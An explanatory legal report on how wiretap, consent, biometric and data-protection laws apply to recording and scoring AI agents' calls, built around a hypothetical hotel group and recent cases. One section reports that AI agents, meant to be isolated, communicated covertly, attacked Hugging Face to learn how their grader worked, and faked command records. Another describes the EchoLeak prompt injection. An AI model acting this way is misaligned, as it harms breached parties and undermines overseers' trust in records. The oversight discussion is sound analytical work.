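# Legal limits on recording and analyzing conversations to oversee AI agents

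## How AI agents' conversations are monitored and where the law applies

Many businesses now let AI agents answer their phones, chats and e-mail. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, here by talking or writing to people or acting on their messages. The business that uses the agent, called its deployer, usually wants to know what the agent told people, so it captures, transcribes, analyzes, stores or reviews the conversations. This practice, called conversation monitoring, helps the deployer catch mistakes, misuse and unsafe behavior, but it also captures the words of people who may never have agreed to be recorded.

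Four bodies of law matter most. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act restricts the interception of communications, and all-party consent laws in some states, including California, require everyone in a conversation to agree to its recording. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) covers measurements of the body, including some of the voice. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost any handling of information about identifiable people. Legislators wrote all four before agents of this kind existed. Nearly all the decided cases concern commercial software that analyzes sales and service calls, rather than monitoring built for AI safety.

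### Why overseers want records

Testing an AI system before release does not catch every failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial attacks and unforeseen uses among the sources of failures that appear only once the system is in use. After such a failure, someone has to work out what the system did and why.

Records of AI agents' activity can help investigators reconstruct an incident afterward. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know of the attack while it was happening. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the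 agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of single agents at work. The transcripts included the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

The investigators established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts also showed the agents reasoning at length about the program that would grade them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal answers. Investigators could hardly have learned this motive from Hugging Face's own server logs.

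The investigators' records were incomplete. After tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, they estimated that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The team also had far too much to read, so it gave most of the reading to AI models, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. In a retrospective assessment of its own system, OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

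When an AI agent answers a business's phone, much of each transcript is what the caller said. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers store complete records of an agent's inputs and outputs by default, which would include callers' words. Without these records, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent misread a request or obeyed a malicious one. The researchers accept that the logs can hold sensitive personal information and want retention policies to weigh that against the needs of an investigation.

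### A hotel group's phone line

The hotel chain Wyndham already uses an AI Concierge to handle calls and text messages to individual hotels. It can book a room without passing the guest to an employee, and it draws on data such as the guest's reservation history and loyalty status (Hotel Technology News, *Wyndham Scales AI Guest Engagement Across More Than 5,000 Hotel Properties*, 2026). An outside company, Canary Technologies, has also supplied Wyndham with a phone agent, which the chain first piloted at more than 700 hotels (Hospitality Net, *Canary and Wyndham Roll Out AI Voice Globally*).

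A hypothetical hotel group has a similar arrangement. Its phone agent takes bookings from callers in California, Illinois and Germany. One outside vendor supplies the agent. Another scores every call for errors and unsafe behavior, and may use the calls to improve its own product. The hotel group keeps transcripts for 90 days, and its staff review a sample. The example doesn't specify what the agent's greeting tells callers about these practices, because the legal result depends on it.

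### The monitoring chain

A common design for a phone agent, the one that *MTVA-Bench* (2026) tests, uses a speech recognizer to turn the caller's words into text, a language model to produce a reply, and a program to speak it. Such an agent has to process the call just to respond. Monitoring begins when somebody keeps the audio or text, or sends it elsewhere for analysis. This often happens by default. For example, the receptionist agent in 365agents' *Can I listen to recordings of AI calls?* records, transcribes and indexes every call unless the default is changed. With chat and e-mail, capture means keeping a copy. The agent vendor normally holds the recording on the deployer's behalf, though the phone carrier may hold it as well. On Google's call-center platform, a recording that fails to upload to the deployer's customer database can stay on the carrier's platform for up to seven days,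 during which, according to Google Cloud's *Call Recording*, the carrier cannot open it.

Transcription spreads the data further. The agent vendor may buy speech recognition from a specialist, which has its own suppliers. Deepgram is one such specialist, and its *Subprocessor list* names Amazon for processing audio and Anthropic for processing interactive text and audio. The language model usually belongs to another company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 365agents' *What data does the AI collect during a call?* explains that this provider receives the relevant part of the transcript during the call. So when a caller asks our hotel group for a double room in Chicago, the request may pass through a carrier, an agent vendor, a transcription company and a model provider before the caller hears an answer.

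A transcript is of little use if the reviewer cannot tell the caller's words from the agent's. Diarization software works out who spoke when and adds time stamps and speaker labels, which need not be names. Sometimes the phone system makes most of this work unnecessary by recording each side separately. For example, DronaHQ, a platform for building agents, offers a stereo setting that keeps caller and agent on separate audio channels. Diarization still matters when the recording mixes the voices or when two people share the caller's end of the line.

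Diarization also makes mistakes. *Anuvani-Diarization* (2026) tested diarization systems on 1,164 recordings in 22 languages of India. The best had an error rate of 16.78%, roughly the share of speaking time that a system misses, falsely detects or assigns to the wrong person. That rate does not apply directly to hotel calls in English or German, but a reviewer who relies on diarization should expect some of the guest's sentences to be labeled as the agent's. Whoever runs the software, here either vendor, holds the audio and the labels. Some systems tell speakers apart by measuring their voices, and whether BIPA applies depends on whether such a measurement is a voiceprint.

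Human reviewers at call centers traditionally audited less than 5 percent of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), but a language model can score all of them. The deployer writes a list of questions, and the model answers them from the transcript. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) gives examples such as whether the agent completed the customer's task and whether it claimed an action that it did not perform. To answer these questions, the model also receives the agent's instructions and a log of its actions in other software, so that it can compare a statement such as "your room is booked" with what happened in the booking system.

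Since May 2026, Amazon has sold a tool that uses generative AI to evaluate AI agents' calls automatically (AWS, *Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions*, 2026). A deployer must turn on conversational analytics before using it (AWS, *Performance evaluations of self-service interactions in Amazon Connect*). In the hotel example, the scoring vendor receives every call, including the thousands in which nothing went wrong.

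How long this data is stored depends heavily on default settings. Retell AI, which hosts voice agents, lets deployers set a retention period of 1 to 730 days but keeps everything indefinitely if they don't set one. Phonic also keeps audio and transcripts indefinitely by default, so that customers can review old conversations and debug the agent, but it allows separate limits for each, such as 30 days for transcripts and a few hours for audio. Webex, a call-center system, keeps new customers' voice recordings for 1,095 days by default. The hotel group's 90-day limit is shorter than these defaults, but it covers only the copies the group controls. A vendor can keep its own copy longer unless the contract forbids it.

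People still have to listen to some of the calls. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared human ratings of telecom and retail calls with those of two OpenAI models. They favored a mixed system, in which models do most of the scoring and people make the judgments that depend on context. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The hotel group's sample therefore serves a purpose, but it also means that an employee who had no part in the call may hear a guest mention an illness or an unlisted phone number.

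The chain can end in a training set. Vendors differ a good deal here:

- Deepgram may use customers' data to train its models unless the customer adds an opt-out instruction to each request, in which case it keeps the data only as long as processing takes.
- AssemblyAI trains on some customer files after a process meant to strip out personal details, but on none from its European servers, according to AssemblyAI's *Are files submitted to the API used for model training*.
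- Google's speech recognition service logs no audio or transcripts by default and offers a discount to customers who agree to logging, as Google Cloud's *Data logging* sets out.

In all three arrangements, the vendor or its business customer makes the choice, and the caller has no say. In the hotel example, the scoring vendor holds the reused calls and uses them for its own benefit as well as the hotel's.

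### Whose words end up in the record

Recording raises concerns for deployers' staff as well as callers. When a receptionist takes over a call from the agent, the recording may continue, and software may score the receptionist's part of the call using the same list of questions it uses for the agent.

Users may also send agents to act for them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which reserves restaurant tables and books flights for its user through a web browser. If a guest's agent phones the hotel, the hotel's recording will contain the guest's name and travel dates even though the guest was never on the call. It is not obvious that a program can agree to a recording on the guest's behalf. The agent may also be logging the call, in which case it holds a record of the hotel's receptionist.

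Outsiders whose messages an agent reads are the hardest people to reach. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's inputs as ones that can come from "any other party", so a deployer that logs inputs also logs outsiders' messages. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could exploit it by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. An investigator would need that e-mail, along with the prompts and outputs that followed. A log that reliably captures the attacker's message will also contain harmless ones from people who wrote to a colleague or a hotel and don't know that an agent read their mail.

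### Where the law attaches

Consent is a person's agreement to the recording or analysis of a conversation. US courts can infer it from conduct, as when a caller hears a recording notice and stays on the line, but the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. The Wiretap Act generally requires consent from only one participant, while the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires it from all of them.

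Interception means using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and many claims require that this happen while the communication is in transit. A scoring vendor that listens to live audio therefore faces more legal risk than one that receives a transcript the next morning, even if both run the same software. The table shows where each step of the hotel group's system could breach these laws, though a deployer with the right consents and contracts may breach none of them.

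| Step | Who holds the data | Law the step can breach |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Agent vendor, for the hotel group; sometimes the phone carrier | Wiretap Act, if no participant consents; all-party consent laws, if anyone has not; GDPR, if the group lacks a legal ground |
| Transcription | Agent vendor, its transcription supplier and the model provider | Wiretap Act and all-party consent laws, if an outside company acquires the words in transit without the required consent; GDPR |
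| Diarization | Whichever vendor runs the software | BIPA, if the software makes voiceprints without the speaker's written agreement; GDPR |
| Automated scoring | Scoring vendor | Wiretap Act and all-party consent laws, above all if the vendor receives calls live; GDPR |
| Storage | Hotel group and every vendor with a copy | GDPR, if anyone keeps the data longer than necessary; BIPA, for stored voiceprints |
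| Human review | Hotel group's staff | GDPR; Wiretap Act and some all-party consent laws, if staff knowingly use an unlawful recording |
| Reuse to train models | Scoring vendor | All-party consent laws and the Wiretap Act, since a vendor with purposes of its own looks more like an eavesdropper; BIPA, if the data include voiceprints; GDPR |

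## The US federal Wiretap Act

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, after finding extensive wiretapping "without the consent of any of the parties". In 1986 the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) extended it to electronic communications such as e-mail, and lawyers now use both names for the same law. The central provision is 18 U.S.C. § 2511, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Under it, anyone who intentionally intercepts a communication, or procures another person to do so, faces up to five years in prison.

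Businesses that monitor calls mainly risk civil suits. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2520, a successful plaintiff can obtain a court order, attorney's fees and, in appropriate cases, punitive damages. The court may also award either the plaintiff's losses plus the violator's profits or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $10,000 or, if the violation lasts more than 100 days, $100 per day. Callers rarely lose money when software transcribes their booking, so most plaintiffs would ask for the $10,000. For a class of 1,000 callers, that comes to $10 million. Judges have some discretion, since Congress wrote that a court "may" award these damages, whereas it wrote "shall" for some satellite and radio cases.

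A court deciding such a suit first asks whether someone used a device to acquire the contents of the call. If so, it asks whether a participant consented and whether the purpose was lawful. A defendant without valid consent needs another exception.

### Was there an interception?

An interception has to acquire a communication's contents, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the act (§ 2510) describe as any information about its substance or meaning. Contents also included the parties' identities and the fact that they had communicated until Congress removed both from the definition in 1986. A transcript or summary of a call therefore counts as contents, but a log showing only that a certain number called a hotel at 9:14 and stayed on the line for six minutes does not.

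The act's definition of interception doesn't mention timing, but the U.S. Department of Justice, in an archived guidance page titled *Definition—"Intercept"*, sides with courts that require the device to acquire the communication as it happens. On that reading, a scoring vendor that opens only stored transcripts probably doesn't intercept anything, although the Stored Communications Act restricts access to some stored messages. Using a transcript of an unlawful recording can still violate section 2511, which separately prohibits people from using or disclosing the contents of an illegal interception if they know or have reason to know where the contents came from.

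### One-party consent

Under § 2511(2)(d), a private person or company may intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has consented beforehand. The other parties need not consent or know about the interception.

In the hotel example, somebody on the hotel's end has almost certainly consented. The act's definition of a "person" includes individuals and companies but not software, so the party to the call is presumably a company behind the AI agent, either the hotel group or the agent vendor. That company can record the call and, by hiring the scoring vendor to listen, consent to the scoring vendor's interception as well. Only one party needs to consent, so the deployer's agreement usually defeats a federal claim.

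Consent also covers most later uses of the calls, because the Wiretap Act bans using their contents only if the interception was illegal. Once the hotel group's consent has made the scoring vendor's access lawful, the vendor can train a model on the calls without breaching the Act, provided it captured only what the group agreed to.

Consent can still lapse partway through a call. Suppose a hotel's AI agent transfers a guest to an independent taxi firm, and the recording continues after the hotel has left the call. The guest and the taxi firm are now the only parties, and neither has consented to the recording.

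The one-party rule is largely why lawyers suing over website tracking long preferred state laws that require everyone's consent, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts expand ECPA wiretapping liability through crime tort exception*. Suits over call analytics followed a similar pattern. In Ambriz v. Google, a leading case about call-center software, the plaintiffs relied only on CIPA, California's all-party consent law, as Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) note in *The Wave Continues to Build*. Plaintiffs in some newer suits add a federal claim, for which they need a way around the one-party rule.

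### Chamberlain v. Granola and the crime-tort exception

Consent does not protect someone who intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or invasion of privacy. A man who records his own phone call to blackmail the other speaker breaks the Wiretap Act, even though he consented as a party to the call.

Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, is trying to use this exception against Granola, whose app takes notes in online meetings. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* describes her complaint, filed in federal court in San Francisco on July 30, 2026. Chamberlain never used the app, but she says it captured her words when someone else in a meeting did. Granola picks up sound from the user's microphone and computer audio and sends it to a transcription vendor while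 people are still talking. It doesn't join the meeting as a visible participant, as some rival apps do, and the complaint quotes a line from Granola's website, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video marker to alert other participants, but both are off by default. On its free and business plans, it uses meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out, and people without an account can't opt out.

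The Granola user takes part in the meeting and has agreed to the transcription, which appears to be a complete defense under the federal one-party consent rule. Chamberlain argues that the recording violated CIPA and other laws, and that these violations defeat the user's consent (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). If a court accepts this argument, a recording that breaches California's all-party consent rule could also breach the federal Wiretap Act, even though one party agreed to it. Chamberlain could then seek federal damages for a nationwide class, which would be much harder to assemble under California law alone.

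The argument has a serious problem because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, requires a criminal or tortious purpose other than the interception itself. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) points out that the torts Chamberlain alleges are essentially the recording. Her reading would also leave little of the rule Congress wrote, because a secret recording in any state that requires all-party consent would automatically become a federal violation, even though federal law on its face permits it. The exception depends on the purpose of the recording, and Granola can say that its purpose was to take notes.

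Model training is a better candidate for a separate wrong because it happens after the capture and benefits Granola more than the user. But Chamberlain would have to show that training on the data is itself a crime or tort, and that Granola captured the meetings in order to train on them. As of August 2026, Granola had not responded on the merits.

Judges have ruled both ways on whether the crime-tort exception applies to website tracking. In Semien v. PubMatic and Krzyzek v. OpenX, both in the federal district where Chamberlain sued, Judge Illston let the exception override one-party consent. But on March 4, 2026, a court in Washington State dismissed a patient's wiretap claim against PeaceHealth Networks, with leave to amend, because PeaceHealth was a direct party to the communication, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court dismisses federal wiretap claim premised on crime tort exception*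 (2026). The patient had alleged that PeaceHealth's website sent health details to an outside company for advertising, in violation of the federal health privacy law HIPAA. In May, a federal judge in California dismissed a similar claim because the plaintiff had not alleged an independent criminal or tortious purpose, but allowed a CIPA claim to continue, according to Mealey's *Privacy Tester's Data-Sharing Suit Partially Dismissed By California Federal Judge* (2026).

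None of these cases involved monitoring to oversee an AI agent, where the defense looks stronger. A hotel group that scores calls to catch wrong prices or dangerous advice has a lawful purpose, even if its greeting is too vague to satisfy California law. A plaintiff has a stronger argument when the scoring vendor uses the calls to improve its own product.

### Lisota v. Heartland Dental and RingCentral

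A provider of communication services may be able to listen without anyone's consent. The most relevant decision is *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC et al* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

Megan Lisota was a patient of Tru Family Dental, a chain of clinics. The chain outsources administration, including after-hours and overflow calls, to Heartland Dental, a dental service organization (DSO). Heartland bought phone service from RingCentral. Lisota alleged that RingCentral's software transcribed calls in real time, summarized them and analyzed tone to help businesses understand callers' emotional state. Heartland used the results to sort callers and find missed chances to book an appointment. One of its executives described a queue of flagged patients whom staff typically called back within 10 minutes.

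Lisota had phoned a clinic several times over two years, giving her name and asking about treatment. She said she never knew of the analysis or agreed to it. In July 2025 she filed a proposed class action under the Wiretap Act alone, suing RingCentral for eavesdropping and Heartland for procuring it.

Both companies argued that Lisota had no standing, the concrete injury that a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. A loss of privacy can qualify if it resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognized, and Judge Lindsay Jenkins considered two such harms. The first, publicity given to someone's private life, didn't fit because RingCentral had not exposed the calls to the public. Jenkins called the company "little more than a ministerial intermediary" and compared it to a vendor that prints and mails a debt collector's letters. She considered RingCentral's use of the calls to improve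 its products purely internal. The second was intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs. Secretly listening to phone calls is a textbook example, so Lisota had standing. She had to show only that her injury was of the same kind, not that she would win a suit for that tort.

She lost on the next issue. The act's definition of a device leaves out equipment that a provider of wire or electronic communication service uses in the ordinary course of its business. If a provider's listening falls within this exception, it is not an interception at all, and nobody needs to have consented. Courts have read "ordinary course" in two ways, both of which Jenkins traced to earlier litigation against Google:

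- On the narrow reading, which Lisota preferred, there must be some link between the need to intercept and the provider's ability to deliver its service.
- On the broad reading, which the defendants preferred, the exception covers anything that furthers the provider's legitimate business purposes.

Jenkins did not choose between them, because she thought RingCentral met even the narrow test. Lisota had argued that patients and clinics can phone each other without AI. But her complaint quoted RingCentral's advertising for an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcripts and summaries, which the company could not deliver without listening to the calls.

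Lisota also named two purposes that she considered separate from phone service: winning more appointments and training RingCentral's AI. Jenkins treated the first as an example of the product at work, and in any case as Heartland's purpose. She held that the second was at least "incidental" to the service because it helped to maintain and improve it. She contrasted this with cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising. Google could argue that advertising paid for Gmail, but Jenkins considered funding a service more clearly separate from it than improving it. Since RingCentral had not intercepted anything under the act, Heartland was not liable for procuring an interception.

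Jenkins left the consent defense undecided, and her reasons matter to any business whose phone number may be answered by more than one company. It was unclear who had answered Lisota's calls. If Heartland had, it was a party to the calls, even though Lisota meant to reach her dentist, and could consent to RingCentral listening. If the clinic's staff had answered, the defense depended on whether the clinic had consented, perhaps through its contract with Heartland. Neither side had briefed that question. Similarly, if a hotel chain's AI agent transfers a caller to the front desk of an independently owned hotel and the recording continues, the chain may need that hotel's consent. RingCentral also argued that a company providing the technology for a call is a party to it, and courts disagree on this point.

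The dismissal on January 13, 2026 was without prejudice, so Lisota could amend her complaint. She did so on February 3, alleging that the AI tools were a separate, optional product and that RingCentral trained its own models on patients' calls, according to the National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026). She also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion. On July 24 Jenkins dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice because Lisota had already had a chance to amend, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. Lisota had objected that the defendants' view would leave the exception without any limit. Jenkins answered that the facts fell "well within the one that plainly exists", as quoted in Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

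Lisota's objection has some force, because if the ordinary course of business depends on what a provider advertises, a provider can widen the exception by advertising more surveillance. Jenkins's limit excludes uses unrelated to the service, such as targeted advertising, but it does little to restrain a company whose service consists of listening to conversations. Other judges need not follow her, and some may not reach the issue so early. In June 2026 a federal judge in California let a Wiretap Act claim over data from the Chrome browser proceed, because Google had not shown at that stage that users had consented or that an exemption applied (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect that the Lisota decision may lead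 future plaintiffs to sue in places with a state wiretap law such as CIPA.

### Would the exception cover safety monitoring?

The hotel group would need the ordinary-course exception mainly if it could not rely on consent, for instance because an independently owned hotel had never authorized the recording. The exception would also defeat an argument like Chamberlain's, because the crime-tort language limits only the consent rule.

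The exception protects providers of electronic communication services, which the U.S. Code defines as services that give users the ability to send or receive communications. RingCentral ran the phone system in Lisota, and the plaintiff did not dispute that it was a provider. The hotel group's scoring vendor receives a copy of each call and returns a score, and guests could still phone the hotel without the vendor. Under the plain words of the definition, the vendor is probably not a provider, and the Lisota decision does not help it.

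The same scoring might qualify for the exception if it came from the company that carries the calls. Amazon's automatic evaluation tool, for example, is part of its call-center platform, which puts Amazon in much the same position as RingCentral. The agent vendor has a good argument if it supplies the phone line along with the agent, but a weaker one if it connects the agent to another company's line. The result is odd because the guest loses the same privacy whoever runs the software, but the exception's history helps explain it. Until 1986, the exception covered only common carriers, such as telephone companies.

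Two neighboring provisions are unlikely to protect a separate vendor. One exempts telephone equipment that a subscriber uses in the ordinary course of its business, including equipment the subscriber connects to the line. The hotel group is the subscriber, but the vendor uses the software, and an analytics server probably doesn't count as telephone equipment. The other, § 2511(2)(a)(i), protects a phone provider's employees and agents when they intercept a call as a necessary part of delivering the service, or to protect the provider's rights or property. It could cover a scoring company working for the phone provider, but not one working for the hotel group.

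This second provision also bars a company that provides voice service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or service quality checks. Sampling calls to find out whether the line is clear counts as such a check. Sampling calls to find out whether an AI agent lied to guests might also count if the provider sells the agent as part of its service, but a judge could reasonably decide that Congress meant only checks of the telephone connection.

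If the monitor counts as a provider, the remaining issue is whether safety review is part of the ordinary course of its business. On the broad reading it almost certainly is, since preventing harm to customers is a legitimate business purpose. On the narrow reading, what the provider sells matters under Lisota. A vendor that offers a phone agent and promises to check every call for errors has a strong case, because an agent that books nonexistent rooms is not delivering the service. Jenkins accepted a looser connection when she allowed RingCentral to train its AI on calls.

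Safety research is harder to defend. If the agent vendor copied hotel calls to build a general test for deception in language models, the copying would have little connection to a guest's room booking, however valuable the test. Monitoring that the vendor never mentioned to the hotel group would be even harder to defend, because the court in Jenkins relied on the fact that RingCentral openly sold its listening as part of the product.

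## State laws that require everyone's consent

A deployer's own consent usually satisfies the federal Wiretap Act, but about a dozen states require consent from every party to the conversation. Plaintiffs who sue over AI call software rely most on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which the state passed in 1967 to replace laws that had allowed recording with one party's consent.

### How CIPA works

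CIPA is part of the California Penal Code, so breaking it is a crime. Businesses worry more about § 637.2, which lets injured people sue for $5,000 per violation. Three other provisions define those violations, and one monitored call can breach all three.

Section 631 is the wiretapping provision. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 631* gives its text, which is one very long sentence. It prohibits:

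- tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorized connection to it;
- reading a communication in transit, or trying to learn its contents, without the consent of all parties;
- using information obtained in either of these ways;
- helping or employing someone else to do any of the above.

Under the ban on helping eavesdroppers, guests can sue a hotel group even if it did not eavesdrop itself. The group may be liable for hiring a scoring vendor that analyzes calls live without the guests' consent, if a court treats the vendor as an eavesdropper.

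Courts apply the ban on reading communications in transit to online messages as well as phone calls, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers. But judges struggle to decide when software "reads" a message "in transit". In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria heard a claim that an eating-disorder clinic's website had passed a patient's communications to Meta. He called CIPA's language "a total mess" and ruled for the clinic because Meta had not tried to read the communications before they arrived. As under the Wiretap Act, a vendor that scores stored transcripts therefore faces less legal risk than one that listens live.

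Section 632, which FindLaw reproduces in full, prohibits using a recording or amplifying device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without everyone's consent. It applies to participants as well as outsiders, so the hotel group can violate it by recording its own calls. Keeping only the agent's half of the conversation may not avoid a violation. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a California appeals court held in Gruber v. Yelp (2020) that a recording could violate the law even if the other person's voice was inaudible.

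Section 632.7 dates from 1992 and covers calls that involve a cell phone or a cordless phone. Lawmakers thought such calls were too easy to overhear by accident, so they banned intentionally recording any of them without consent, even if the call was not confidential. For years federal judges disagreed about whether the ban applied to people on the call. Judges in suits against the hotel chains Omni and Best Western, for example, thought it did, while the judge in a suit against Hilton thought it covered only outsiders.

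The California Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.* (2021), a case about an 18-second phone call. An employee of the lender LoanMe called for a borrower, reached her husband, Jeremiah Smith, and learned that she was out. LoanMe recorded the call. The court held that participants in a call also need consent to record it. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye reasoned that people who take part in a call agree to be heard by the other side, but not necessarily to be recorded.

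### When a call is confidential

The test for whether a conversation is confidential under § 632 has little to do with secrets, so even a hotel booking may qualify. The test comes from a family dispute that Justice Kennard describes in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002). Honorine Flanagan secretly taped her husband's phone calls with his son Michael, who sued her. Several of the calls were mundane. Michael asked for directions in one, and in four he reminded his father to tell a gatekeeper that he was coming.

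Lower courts had disagreed about whether such calls qualify. Some required a reasonable expectation that nobody would repeat the content to others. The Supreme Court unanimously adopted a test that is easier for plaintiffs to meet, under which a call is confidential if a participant can reasonably expect that nobody is listening in or recording. Kennard distinguished repeating a conversation later from sharing it immediately with an "unannounced second auditor", which may be a person or a machine. She concluded that CIPA mainly addresses immediate sharing.

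In California, a guest's request for a double room is confidential if nothing suggests that anyone is recording it. The guest's case is stronger if the hotel gives no notice of recording. Californians are used to hearing a notice when a business records a call, as the California Supreme Court observed in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), so a caller who hears none may reasonably assume that no one is recording.

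Courts generally presume that written messages such as e-mails, chats and texts are not confidential, because the recipient has a copy and can easily share it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two cases in which plaintiffs overcame this presumption. Google had told users that it would protect searches in its private browsing mode, and the health app Flo had promised not to disclose what women entered about their reproductive health. A guest would therefore have trouble using § 632 against a hotel that logs its web chat, unless the hotel had promised privacy. She could still sue under § 631, which doesn't require confidentiality, if a vendor read the chat in transit.

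### Does "this call may be recorded" cover an AI vendor?

A business can comply with § 632 by telling everyone at the start of the call that it intends to record. The court reasoned in Kearney that anyone who objects can then hang up. A caller who stays on the line has usually consented and can no longer expect privacy.

It is less clear how much information the notice must give the caller. LoanMe played only a beep, three seconds into the call. The trial judge listened to the recording and decided that the beep was enough, but the Supreme Court did not rule on that point, as the law firm Severson & Werson notes.

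Galanter v. Cresta Intelligence is a proposed class action filed in June 2025 over a call that Judy Galanter made from California to a business. She spoke to a human agent and accepts that she heard a notice that the call might be "monitored or recorded for quality purposes". She alleges that Cresta, an AI vendor working for the business, recorded, transcribed and analyzed the call. She claims nobody told her that an outside AI company was involved, or that Cresta's platform learns from live calls and helps to train future models. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the suit as a test of whether generic quality notices are adequate.

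The notice weakens Galanter's case under § 632. Someone who has just heard that a call may be recorded can hardly expect that nobody is recording it, so the call is probably not confidential under the Flanagan test.

Section 631 suits Galanter better because it requires her consent to Cresta's listening, regardless of what she expected. Cresta can argue that she agreed to monitoring and that businesses routinely use outside software for it. Galanter can answer that she agreed only to monitoring by the business she had called, for the purpose it gave her. Kennard's phrase about an unannounced second auditor supports her, as does Shah v. Fandom (2024), a website-tracking case in which a federal judge asked whether the user had agreed to "the specific use or collection".

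Her argument is strongest on model training, since no ordinary caller would understand "quality purposes" to include building another company's product. It is weaker against monitoring that only oversees the agent. When the hotel group's vendor checks whether the agent quoted the right price, that is quality monitoring in the ordinary sense, and the notice omits only who does it. A court could still find that omission decisive, but the hotel group can easily avoid the argument by mentioning the vendor and its use of AI in the greeting.

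A caller who knows that she is talking to an AI agent must also realize that software is processing her words. In a footnote to the LoanMe decision, Cantil-Sakauye suggested that people who send a fax or text may consent to the recipient's recording it, because those media work by recording messages. The same reasoning could cover the transcription that an agent needs in order to reply. It would not cover a second company that scores the call, and it may not fully protect the agent's vendor either. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston let claims under §§ 631 and 632 proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for restaurants such as Domino's. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), she used the capability test, which treats a vendor as a third party if it can use the conversation for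 its own purposes.

### Guerra v. Papa John's and internet telephony

Section 632.7 may not cover AI phone agents' calls, because the agents don't use handsets. The section's text (also on FindLaw) lists five pairs of devices: two cell phones, a cell phone and a landline telephone, two cordless phones, a cordless phone and a landline telephone, and a cordless phone and a cell phone. It doesn't mention internet calls.

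Papa John's sends customers' calls to a call center that Cognizant operates. The plaintiffs in Guerra v. Papa John's alleged that Cognizant recorded these calls without consent. On June 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court in Northern California granted summary judgment to both companies because Cognizant's staff used internet telephony. According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026), she reasoned that the legislature listed devices in pairs, one for each end of a call, so the law applies only when both ends use a listed device.

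The plaintiffs replied that this left a large loophole. Beeler answered that lawmakers had dealt with internet telephony elsewhere and could have added it here. The plaintiffs also argued that Cognizant's system was a landline because it ran over wires. Beeler pointed out that the statute refers to a "landline telephone" and that plugging a laptop into an Ethernet cable doesn't make it a telephone.

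Cognizant's call center had human staff, but the reasoning applies even more clearly to an AI agent that runs on a server and takes calls over the internet. The protection could still end partway through a call if the agent transfers a guest on a cell phone to a front desk with a traditional landline and the recording continues, because the call would then involve one of the listed pairs.

Beeler is one federal judge, and California's own courts can disagree with her ruling. They would find some support in the LoanMe decision, which describes § 632.7 as covering calls between a cell or cordless phone "and another device", although the court was not considering what the other device had to be. They could also cite Kennard, who wrote that CIPA protects callers from secret recording whatever type of telephone they use.

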